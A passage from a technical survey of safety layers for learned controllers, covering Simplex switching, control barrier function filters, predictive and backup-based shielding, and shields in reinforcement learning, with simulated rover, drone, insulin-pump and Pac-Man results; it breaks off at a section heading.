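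They applied the distance rule to a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. That distance is made up of 0.2 metres to brake, a required clearance of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for the blind spots between sensors. The learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five control cycles, so control can't switch back and forth every cycle. The exact size of the margin made little difference to the rover's behaviour in their tests.

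### Retraining after a rejected command

Return switching is more useful if the learned controller does not repeat the mistake that triggered the switch to the fallback. Neural Simplex therefore retrains the network while the fallback is in control. In every cycle, the network still proposes a command, but only a simulator carries it out. The network receives a large penalty if the monitor would have rejected the command, and an ordinary performance reward otherwise. This retraining does not affect the safety proof.

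Phan and colleagues first trained the rover's network for 5 million steps to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs with the safety layer on, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the network at several stages without the safety layer, using the same 1,000 starting points. A test run ended as soon as the network proposed a command that the monitor would have rejected.

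| Outcome in 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed a command the monitor would reject | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Another 3 million steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because retraining concentrates on the situations the network handles badly. But the obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the table does not show how well the improvement carries over to new surroundings. 8 failures in 1,000 runs is also still far too many for a controller without a safety layer.

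The second test was an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low, and the controller can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The fallback can only turn the pump off, so the monitor has to switch to it while stopping insulin is still enough to keep glucose above 4 mmol/L. Return switching is medically necessary because the patient's glucose will eventually rise too high if the pump stays off.

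Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained this network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When tested without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network did so in none. This is a large improvement, but the original network was very poor and the simulations used a simplified model of a patient.

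A third experiment, on a simulated inverted pendulum, suggests that a safety layer that corrects a network during training can leave it dependent on the correction. In one version of the training, the safety layer replaced each bad command with the fallback's, and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own bad command, with a penalty attached. After a million training steps, networks trained the first way proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, typically within about 15 steps, while networks trained the second way never did.

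### NASA's machine-checked proof

A proof on paper can contain errors, and the two-line argument above leaves out what happens between checks. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, NASA Langley Research Center, 2024) proves general safety rules for Simplex that cover continuous motion. The proofs use Plaidypvs, a tool for reasoning about systems that mix software steps with physical movement. Plaidypvs works inside PVS, theorem-proving software that checks every step of a proof.

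Their main rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three conditions, which engineers must then prove for their own machine:

1. The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitor accepts that state or the fallback can take over from it.
2. From a safe state, the untrusted controller can't break the safety rule before the next check, and at that check the monitor either still accepts the state or the fallback can take over.
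3. Once the fallback has taken over from such a state, it keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

For designs in which the fallback returns control, a second rule adds the condition that it does so only in states the monitor accepts. A third rule, for recovery, establishes that at least one possible run of the system leads back to such a state, which is weaker than showing that every run does.

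Slagel and colleagues applied the rules to three drone tasks: following another drone at a safe distance, moving sideways to avoid an oncoming one, and staying inside a fixed area. The proofs produced design requirements as well as guarantees. For the first task, the proof held only if the time between checks was no longer than the time the drone needs to brake from its top speed to its minimum speed.

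In the third task, a fixed-wing drone flies freely in an inner circle, and the fallback turns it around if it enters the surrounding band. The band must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can fly between checks plus twice its turning radius. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and turns at 0.5 radians per second has a turning radius of 40 metres. With checks every 0.1 seconds, it needs a band of 82 metres. Only 2 of those metres are due to the delay between checks, so turning more tightly can narrow the band much more than checking more often.

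The proofs treat the learned controller as a black box but assume limits on what it can do. In the drone examples it can't exceed a known maximum speed, and in the car example it can't accelerate at more than 3 m/s². Condition 2 would be impossible to prove without some such limit. A vehicle's limit can come from the physics of its engine or from a simple device that caps the command, so engineers can establish it without understanding the network. The proofs also concern mathematical models in one or two dimensions. Slagel and colleagues leave aside the difficulties of building such a system at industrial scale, where the sensors, processor and compiled code would each need separate evidence.

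## Safety filters that check the fallback at run time or correct the command

Simplex depends on a safe set that engineers prove in advance. NASA's researchers could do this for drones modelled in one or two dimensions, but for most complex machines nobody can compute the whole set. Some methods avoid this by simulating the fallback during operation and checking only the state that the machine is about to enter. Others change the learned controller's command just enough to keep the machine safe. These corrections are smoother than switching to the fallback, though the basic version still needs a safe set in advance.

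### Why nobody can compute the whole safe set

The standard exact method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. Let l(x) be a safety margin that stays positive as long as the machine breaks no rule. For every state x, the analysis finds the smallest margin the machine would have from then on under the best possible control:

V(x) = maxᵤ minₜ l(x(t))

If V(x) is positive, there is a way to control the machine that keeps it safe over the period considered, starting in state x. Versions that allow for disturbances assume the worst possible disturbance.

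A computer usually stores V on a grid that covers all possible states. With 100 values per variable, a car approaching a wall needs 10,000 grid points, since its state is a distance and a speed. Five variables need 10 billion points, and a 16-variable model of an F-16 needs 10³². A computer with 100 times the memory and speed could handle only one more variable. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) both put the practical limit at around five variables.

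One exception is a system that splits into parts that do not affect each other. Chen and Tomlin can analyse each part separately and reconstruct the exact answer for the whole. DeepReach, a deep-learning method, approximates V for larger systems, but someone must then show that the approximation is good enough. Obstacles make the problem larger, because a robot that works in unfamiliar places needs a safe set that covers every arrangement of them. Ten obstacles on a floor add 20 variables for their positions alone.

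### Simulating the fallback

It is much easier to check one state than to map all of them. The monitor simulates the fallback from that state and accepts the state if the path breaks no rule and ends in a small region that engineers have already proved safe. Hobbs and colleagues call the resulting safe set implicit, because nobody ever writes down its boundary:

S = { x : φ(t; x) ∈ C for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and φ(T; x) ∈ C_b }

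Here φ(t; x) is the state after the fallback has run for time t starting from x, C is the constraint set and C_b is the known safe region. For a car, C_b might be the states where it is parked off the road. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so C_b might instead consist of circles it can fly indefinitely.

Model predictive shielding applies this test in every control cycle. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives the algorithm:

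1. The learned controller proposes a command, and the monitor simulates one step to find the state it would lead to.
2. From that state, the monitor simulates the fallback for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated path reaches the known safe region without breaking a rule, the machine carries out the learned controller's command.
4. If the path breaks a rule, or N steps pass without reaching the region, the machine carries out the fallback's command.

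The safety proof follows the same two cases as the one for Simplex. It assumes that the machine starts in the known safe region and behaves exactly as the model predicts. The computation per cycle grows only in proportion to N. A monitor that runs out of time can reject the command.

Engineers also have less to verify. Bastani divides the fallback into a recovery controller, which drives the machine to the safe region, and a simple controller that holds it there. Only the second needs a proof. The monitor tests the recovery controller's path before relying on it, so that controller can be a trained network, and a bad one leads to more interventions but not to accidents.

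Bastani tested this on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The learned controller and the recovery controller were both neural networks trained on runs of 200 steps. In runs that long, the learned controller was always safe by itself, so the safety layer only slowed it down. In runs of 1,000 steps, the pole was outside its permitted angle almost all the time without the layer, and never with it. A version of the layer without the recovery controller was also safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the small region where safety had been proved.

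### gatekeeper and false interventions

Model predictive shielding always assumes that the fallback will take over after one step. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, proposed a method that considers later handovers too. It works like this:

1. The monitor simulates the main controller for some time T_S and then the fallback for a further time T_B.
2. It repeats this for a range of values of T_S, up to a limit T_H.
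3. Among the paths that stay safe and end in the known safe region, it commits to the one with the largest T_S.
4. If no path passes, the machine continues along the last path that did, including the switch to the fallback at the end.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) proves that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper. Both apply the same test to the same kind of path, but shielding tries only one switching time T_S, the length of one control cycle. Gatekeeper's search includes that value, so it accepts the main controller in every state where shielding does. It can also accept the main controller where shielding does not, because a later switch may be safe when an immediate one is not.

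These filters test whether the fallback would be safe, not whether the main controller would be. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup" and illustrate it with a simulated highway. The car's own lane is clear, another car is in the next lane, and the fallback would move to an empty lane beyond it. Model predictive shielding changes lanes even though driving straight on is safe, because it requires an escape route that works almost immediately. gatekeeper detects that the fallback will work later and stays in the lane.

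In a second simulation, a robot had to get down a narrow hallway while an obstacle swept through it repeatedly at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a side pocket. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept returning to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then left.

gatekeeper gets this freedom by relying on longer predictions. In the hallway it considered up to 10 seconds of the main controller followed by 12 of the fallback, so the monitor needed to know where the obstacle would be 22 seconds ahead. That's easy in a simulation and much harder with real pedestrians. Panagou is also an author of both papers, and the scenarios seem designed to bring out the difference, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks. The theorem does, as long as both filters use the same model and fallback.

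### Black-Box Simplex

Black-Box Simplex removes the need for a verified fallback controller altogether. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use the fallback only to suggest plans, and the monitor stores the latest plan that it has found to be safe. In each cycle:

1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller builds a sequence of commands that starts with this one and then tries to bring the machine to safety.
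3. The monitor checks whether the sequence is permanently safe, meaning that the machine would break no rule during the sequence or afterwards, if it repeated the last command forever.
4. If so, the sequence replaces the stored one. Otherwise the old sequence stays.
5. The machine carries out the first command in the stored sequence and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

If the fallback controller crashes or produces nonsense, the machine still has the rest of an earlier command sequence that passed the check. The safety theorem therefore holds whatever the two controllers do, provided that the first stored sequence is permanently safe and the monitor never accepts one that isn't. This follows because the stored sequence is permanently safe at the start, the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe one, and carrying out its first command leaves a remainder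 that is also permanently safe.

A monitor that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, which they call transparency. They show that the learned controller's command always goes through if three conditions hold. Every command the learned controller proposes must leave some permanently safe sequence available, the fallback controller must find such a sequence whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every permanently safe sequence. The second condition is very hard to meet for a complex machine, so the theorem describes an ideal that real systems can approach.

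In their first case study, simulated robots on a circle had to swap places with the robots opposite while staying at least 1.7 units apart. With seven robots, the fallback controller produced a plan at step 11 in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected plans ten times, but every robot reached its target and the smallest separation was 1.724.

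The second used simulated F-16s that flew towards the centre of a circle. The fallback controller consisted of neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were designed for pairs of aircraft, and Mehmood and colleagues adapted them to larger groups. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Neural networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
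|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft at the closest point | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

In the four-aircraft case, both systems were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. In the 15-aircraft case, the aircraft flew something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. The state in this case had 240 variables, far too many for a grid.

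Simulation may be too slow for the run-time check. The laptop simulated one aircraft at 55 times real time, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. If one processor simulates all 15 aircraft in turn, it can cover only about seven seconds of flight for each aircraft in those two seconds, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. If a check finished late, the aircraft would stay safe by continuing on the stored plan, but the learned controller would spend less time in control. A real system would therefore probably need parallel or faster simulation.

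### Correcting the command with a control barrier function

All of the methods so far choose between the learned controller's command and something quite different. A control barrier function lets a filter make small corrections instead. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and for which some available command always satisfies

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under command u, and γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The condition lets the machine approach the edge of the safe set, but more and more slowly as it gets closer. In the worst case h shrinks exponentially, as h(0)e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative.

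The filter then solves a small optimization problem in every cycle. If u_L is the learned controller's command, it finds the u that

minimizes ‖u − u_L‖²

subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + γh(x) ≥ 0, with u within the limits of the motors or brakes

The constraint is the barrier condition, written for a machine that moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The constraint is linear in u and the quantity to minimize is quadratic, so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

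For a car approaching a wall, a suitable function is the distance that would be left over after full braking:

h = gap − v²/(2b)

Suppose the brakes can slow the car at b = 5 m/s² and γ is 1 per second. The gap shrinks at speed v, so under acceleration a, h changes at the rate −v − va/b. Putting this into the barrier condition gives a limit on acceleration:

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

| Gap at 20 m/s | h | What the filter permits |
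|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 30 m | Acceleration up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | No acceleration |
| 50 m | 10 m | Braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 40 m | 0 m | Full braking at 5 m/s² |

If the learned controller's command is within the limit, the filter does not change it. By comparison, the Simplex monitor in the earlier example lets the car accelerate at 3 m/s² until the gap is 43 metres and then brakes fully.

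The gap alone would not work as h, because at any instant it shrinks at speed v regardless of acceleration, so the condition would not limit the command. The choice of h must also account for the limits of the brakes. With h as defined above, full braking at 5 m/s² makes ḣ exactly zero, which satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so a valid command always exists. For a machine with many moving parts and several safety rules, proving that a valid command always exists is about as hard as finding a large invariant set, the problem that simulating the fallback was supposed to avoid.

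### Corrections that look ahead

Some filters combine small corrections with simulation. Backup CBF, one of the methods that Kim and colleagues compare, defines h as the smallest safety margin along the fallback's simulated path. It then solves a single quadratic program that imposes a barrier condition at each of many points on that path. The fallback influences the correction but takes control only if engineers add a separate rule for when the program has no solution.

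A predictive safety filter does not need a fixed fallback path. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter search for a whole plan of N commands, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that

minimizes ‖u_L − u₀‖

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), with every state in the constraint set, every command within its limits, and x_N in a known safe region

The machine carries out only u₀, and the filter solves the problem again in the next cycle. The learned controller's command goes through unchanged if at least one plan that starts with it works. The filter can therefore accept commands that a simple fallback could not recover from, but it has to solve a much larger problem, which may be slow or difficult for a nonlinear machine.

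### How the approaches compare

The methods differ most in what engineers have to prove beforehand:

| Method | Proof needed in advance | Work in each cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | h is valid throughout the safe set, within the limits of the actuators | One small quadratic program |
| Model predictive shielding | A small safe region and a controller that stays in it | One simulation |
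| gatekeeper | The same | Many simulations |
| Black-Box Simplex | The monitor's check is correct, and one safe starting plan | Building and simulating one plan |
| Predictive safety filter | A small safe region and a controller that stays in it | An optimization over a whole plan |

Kim and colleagues measured computing time and how often each filter left the main controller's command unchanged, averaged over five simulated runs. The main controllers were conventional ones, not trained networks.

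| Filter | Hallway: command unchanged | Hallway: computing time | Highway: command unchanged | Highway: computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | 10.3 ms | 60.8% | 27.9 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 1.3 ms | 67.5% | 2.6 ms |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | 10.9 ms | 100% | 3.6 ms |
| gatekeeper, simulations in parallel | 87.5% | 1.3 ms | 100% | 3.0 ms |

Every filter was fast enough for the monitor's checks, which came every 100 milliseconds in the hallway and every 50 on the highway. Backup CBF's low percentages exaggerate how much it interfered, because it counts as intervening even when it changes a command only slightly. But it failed to reach the goal in the hallway, so its corrections hurt its performance there.

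*Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) compares gatekeeper with a barrier-function filter and with full trajectory optimization. Three simulated vehicles had to fly in formation past 24 zones within reach of enemy weapons. Total computing time was 3.6 seconds for gatekeeper, 9.5 for the barrier filter and 303 for trajectory optimization. Only gatekeeper kept every vehicle out of the zones. The barrier filter also changed the lead vehicle's path, which was already safe, because the vehicle approached a zone faster than the barrier condition allows. However, nobody had shown that the functions in this filter were valid barrier functions, given the vehicles' tight limits on speed and turning. The barrier filter's results are therefore evidence only about filters that lack this proof.

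Faster versions of the optimizing filters exist. Solving a quadratic program can still be burdensome for a controller that runs at very high rates. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) derived a formula that gives the solution directly, in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) reports an approximation that cut computing time by up to a factor of 100 for a predictive filter controlling the temperature of a simulated building, with similar accuracy in tracking the target.

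Filters that correct the command are clearly smoother than those that switch to a fallback. Hobbs and colleagues ran two switching filters and two barrier filters on the same simulated vehicle, with a main controller that always commanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. The switching filters jumped from full acceleration to full braking, while the barrier filters eased off gradually. The trade-off was that the barrier filters kept the vehicle slightly further from the edge of the safe set.

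### When the model is wrong

Easing off early also helps when the brakes are weaker than modelled. Suppose a car cruising at 20 m/s can brake at only 4 m/s², but its safety layer is set for 5 m/s². With a switch that brakes fully from 43 metres, the car hits the wall at about 7.5 m/s. The barrier filter with γ = 1 starts to slow the car at 60 metres, but eventually commands more braking than the car can produce, and the car hits the wall at about 4.6 m/s. With γ = 0.5, the filter starts at 80 metres and the car stops in time. The car would still hit the wall if its brakes were weak enough, and the filter causes some unnecessary slowing on every approach. A switching layer could get a similar margin by braking earlier.

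When a filter simulates the machine's path, errors in the model build up, so predictions further ahead are less reliable. One solution is to compute every state the machine might reach within stated limits on the error, and require all of them to be safe. Mehmood and colleagues did this in about 2 milliseconds for the seven robots, which had 28 state variables in total. Their robots followed linear equations, and this calculation is much harder for nonlinear machines.

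Wabersich and Zeilinger instead aim for safety with a chosen probability. They assume that the real state lies within a tube around the plan. The tube widens with each step, so the filter keeps later steps of the plan further from the limits. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) points out that if a machine's movements are truly random, an absolute guarantee is generally impossible.

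Safety filters can fall short of their theoretical guarantees in the field. *“Provably Safe” in the Wild* reports outdoor tests of a barrier-function filter on a drone that used cameras to estimate its state. The filter failed to maintain safety in 4 of 16 tests.

### When the optimization has no solution

A filter that corrects commands can reach a state in which no command satisfies all of its conditions. In the car example, the filter requires braking of at least 2.5 m/s² at a gap of 50 metres. If another car is close behind, a second barrier condition might limit braking to 1 m/s². Either condition alone is easy to meet, but no command meets both. If the brakes are weak, even a single condition can require more braking than the car can provide.

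*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports 100 simulated trials of a ground robot. One barrier-based method broke the safety rule 8 times because its quadratic program had no solution, while three other methods kept the robot safe in every trial.

Engineers have to decide in advance what the machine does in this situation. A common choice is to relax the conditions and pick the command that violates them least, as Agrawal and Panagou did for their barrier filter. The machine then still receives a sensible command, but the safety guarantee no longer applies. Hobbs and colleagues recommend having a backup controller ready, so a barrier filter may need a fallback after all.

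Predictive safety filters handle a failed search better, because the plan from the previous cycle is still available. If Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter finds no new plan of N steps, it looks for a shorter one that reaches the safe region by the time the old plan would have. If the model is accurate, such a plan must exist, because the rest of the old plan is one. If the filter keeps failing to find a full-length plan, the machine reaches the safe region after N steps, and the controller with the safety proof takes over. Black-Box Simplex uses its stored sequence in a similar way.

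A large disturbance, such as a gust that pushes a drone far off its path, can make the old plan useless too. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery method for such cases and proves that the machine will move back towards the states in which the original problem has a solution, though the machine may break safety rules on the way.

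## Shields in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many practice runs (episodes), it adjusts its rule for choosing actions (its policy) to collect as much reward as possible. It learns what an unfamiliar action does only by trying it.

Subtracting reward for unsafe actions makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out. During training, the agent has to crash before the penalty can have any effect. After training, a policy that maximizes average reward may still cause rare crashes. Suppose a shortcut gains 10 points and carries a 1 percent risk of a crash with a 500-point penalty. The risk subtracts 5 points on average, so the best policy takes the shortcut. A penalty above 1,000 points would reverse this, but the designer would have to know the risk to choose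 that number. Even with the right penalty, a trained network only approximates the best policy and might still take the shortcut.

A shield blocks unsafe actions before the machine carries them out, both during training and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea from earlier work on hand-designed systems. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers first applied shields to computer games and have only recently moved on to robots and automated driving. Most safety filters work directly with continuous positions and speeds, whereas a shield is usually built from a model with a finite number of states. A computer can often find the whole safe set for such a model, but not for most continuous machines.

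### Computing a shield

Engineers first write the safety rule in a formal language. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. It must never overflow or run dry, and its inflow valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the rule is

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

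∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

G means "at every second" and X means "one second later". The second line requires that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that.

The next step is a model that contains only what matters for safety. For the tank, this is the water level to the nearest litre, the recent valve settings and limits on the flow. Between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. The model omits the heater's energy use, which the agent is trying to minimize. The model and the rule combined have 602 states.

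Leaving out features that are irrelevant to safety can greatly reduce the computation needed for a shield. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, computed shields for the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while being chased by ghosts. Which dots remain affects the score but not the risk of being caught. Leaving the dots out shrank the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

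The computation then treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome the model allows. Let U be the set of unsafe states and T(s, a) the set of possible outcomes of action a in state s. Starting from U, the algorithm works backwards to find every state from which the opponent can force an accident:

D₀ = U

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ { s : for every action a, some state in T(s, a) is in Dᵢ }

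The algorithm stops when a round removes no more states. The remaining states form the safe set W, and the shield permits action a in state s only if every state in T(s, a) is in W. Each state in W has at least one such action, because the algorithm removes any state without one. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

In the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, so from 94 litres the tank could reach 100. The valve can safely close only when the level is at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres may drain before it can open again.

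Könighofer and colleagues illustrate the backward search with a delivery drone on a grid. Columns are numbered from west to east, and rows are lettered from south to north. Cells 5A and 5B are buildings. A southwest wind can turn a move north or east into a diagonal move to the northeast. To make the example run for a second round, suppose that 5C is a building too and that the drone chooses only between north and east:

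| Round | Cells added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5A, 5B, 5C | Buildings |
| 1 | 4A | North can drift into 5B, and east always hits a building |
| 1 | 4B | North can drift into 5C, and east always hits a building |
| 2 | 3A | North can drift into 4B, and east leads to 4A or 4B |

A drone in 3A is two moves from the nearest building, but no choice of moves can rule out a collision. The shield therefore has to keep drones out of 3A.

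### Accepting a small risk

Treating the wind as an opponent is very cautious if it rarely blows the drone off course, and in some environments this assumption leaves no safe action. A probabilistic shield instead uses the probability of each outcome of each action, usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP).

The shield permits an action if the chance of an accident within the next h steps is at most a threshold ε, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable chance of an accident within h steps of state s:

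x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For unsafe states, x is always 1, and for all others, x(s, 0) is 0. If the wind diverts 5 percent of moves, flying north from 4A carries a 5 percent risk in the first step. A second move north, from 4B, raises the total to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75 percent. A shield with a 5 percent threshold therefore permits the move if it calculates risk over one step but blocks it over two.

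The horizon h has to be finite because small risks add up. A risk of 0.1 percent per step amounts to 2 percent over 20 steps but more than 99 percent over 5,000. With no time limit, the shield would therefore be almost as strict as one that allows no risk. Designers can set h to the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

Könighofer and colleagues tested three thresholds on a simulated drone in wind, with a horizon of 20 steps. Without a shield, the agent learned to take the shortest and narrowest route between buildings, despite a penalty for crashing. With thresholds of 3 and 5 percent, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a threshold of zero, it took a long detour. Lower thresholds led to fewer crashes, as expected. The agent learned faster and earned more reward with the two shields that allowed some risk than with no shield or the strictest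 one.

Jansen and colleagues used a relative test instead. Their shield permits an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. This test always leaves at least one action available. But if the safest action carries a 30 percent risk, the shield also permits one that carries 60 percent.

### Repeated risks can break the overall limit

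Neither test limits the total risk of a run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which the chance of an accident must not exceed 10 percent over four steps. At each step the agent can choose A or B, and any policy that chooses B at most once meets the limit. The shield permits B at the second step because the agent could still choose A from then on. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent may choose B every time. If B carries a 10 percent risk and A carries none, the total risk is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent.

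The shield could instead forbid B if the agent has already used it, but such shields are harder to compute. They also restrict the agent because of past risks that turned out well. Forbidding B altogether works here, but in other models the same policy would leave the agent no permitted action. Könighofer and colleagues therefore accept the weaker guarantee. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same choice to keep the computation manageable.

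Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can solve this problem perfectly. Suppose chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability, and the overall limit on accidents is 50 percent. On each side the agent can choose a safe action or one that always causes an accident. A policy that takes the dangerous action on only one side is within the limit, whichever side that is, but one that takes it on both sides always ends in an accident.

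When the agent has gone left and proposes the dangerous action, the run so far does not show what it would have done on the right. A shield that blocks the action on either side interferes with a policy that was within the limit, while one that permits it on both sides lets the agent exceed the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that such a counterexample exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 100 percent. With a limit of zero, however, the worst-case shield both guarantees safety and permits every safe policy.

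Designers therefore have to give up either some safe policies or the guarantee that the limit holds. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about the paths the agent did not take. It keeps the limit, but in tests it permitted only the same actions as a worst-case shield. An "optimistic" shield assumes the best about those paths, so it permits every safe policy but also some unsafe ones.

Heck and colleagues also found a more useful compromise, which starts with a strict shield and goes through recorded choices one at a time, permitting each only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The shield is always safe and gradually becomes less restrictive, though this may take a very large number of recorded choices. The method can also learn from new episodes, as long as the shield changes only between them. Changing the shield during an episode can allow unsafe policies, even if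 every version of it is safe by itself.

### Limiting the choices or replacing the action

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and the agent picks one. Several common learning algorithms have versions that accept such a list. In post-shielding, the agent chooses freely, and the shield replaces the action if it is unsafe. This works with almost any algorithm, but it can slow learning because the agent is then rewarded for an action it did not choose.

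Say the agent chooses to fly east towards a building, the shield sends it north, and it earns 10 points. The designer has to decide what the agent should learn from this:

- It could credit the 10 points to north, the action that the drone carried out. Könighofer and colleagues recommend this.
- It could credit them to east. The agent then has no reason to stop proposing east, which is harmless only while the shield is on.
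- It could record a penalty for east. The agent learns to avoid the action without ever crashing, though this still doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids it.

Alshiekh and colleagues tried the last two options. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield took the first safe one. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving obstacle, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the best path. Penalties led to longer routes in that task.

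Post-shielding does not stop a learning algorithm from converging, as long as the shield always replaces actions in the same way in the same situation, because the shield and the environment together then act as a different environment for the agent. This argument does not cover how long learning takes or how the agent behaves once the shield is removed.

### Early results

In the 2018 experiments, shields took less than 7 seconds to compute and prevented every violation. A simulated car with a shield learned to drive around a block without ever hitting a wall, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In a simple version of Pac-Man, the shielded agent cleared the maze in every episode. Agents with and without a shield both learned the best policy for the water tank, but the shielded agents learned it much sooner.

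These were small problems. Jansen and colleagues ran larger Pac-Man mazes with a probabilistic shield that looked 10 steps ahead, and measured how many of 300 training games the agent won:

| Maze | Ghosts | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
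| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

The benefit disappeared in the largest maze because three or four ghosts can surround the player over more than 10 steps. Each move passes the shield's test until no good move is left. The shield still raised the average score there because the player survived longer.

### When the agent sees only part of the state

All of these shields require the exact state, but a robot with a limited view might only know that another robot is somewhere behind a wall. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022), the shield keeps a list of every state the system could be in and updates it after each action and observation. It permits an action only if the agent can still stay safe and reach its goal whichever list results.

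This method requires a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. The model must include every transition that can happen. If the rule only requires avoiding bad states, the model may also include transitions that never happen, which makes the shield stricter but no less safe.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps from an uncertain starting point. In some runs they removed the shield during training. The table gives averages over the six tasks for one learning algorithm, trained for 5,000 episodes:

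| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Four of the six tasks penalized failure, so the top row also shows that a penalty can achieve little when the agent can't see the whole state. Without a shield, giving the agent the list of possible states helped it learn but did not keep it safe.

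A shield helps little when an agent rarely gets near danger. In one task, an agent had to reach an exit while evading a faster robot that it could not always see. With a shield, an agent choosing at random among the permitted actions reached the exit in 8 percent of episodes, compared with about 1 percent without the shield. The trained agent did only slightly better with a shield than without one.

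### Do agents come to depend on the safety layer?

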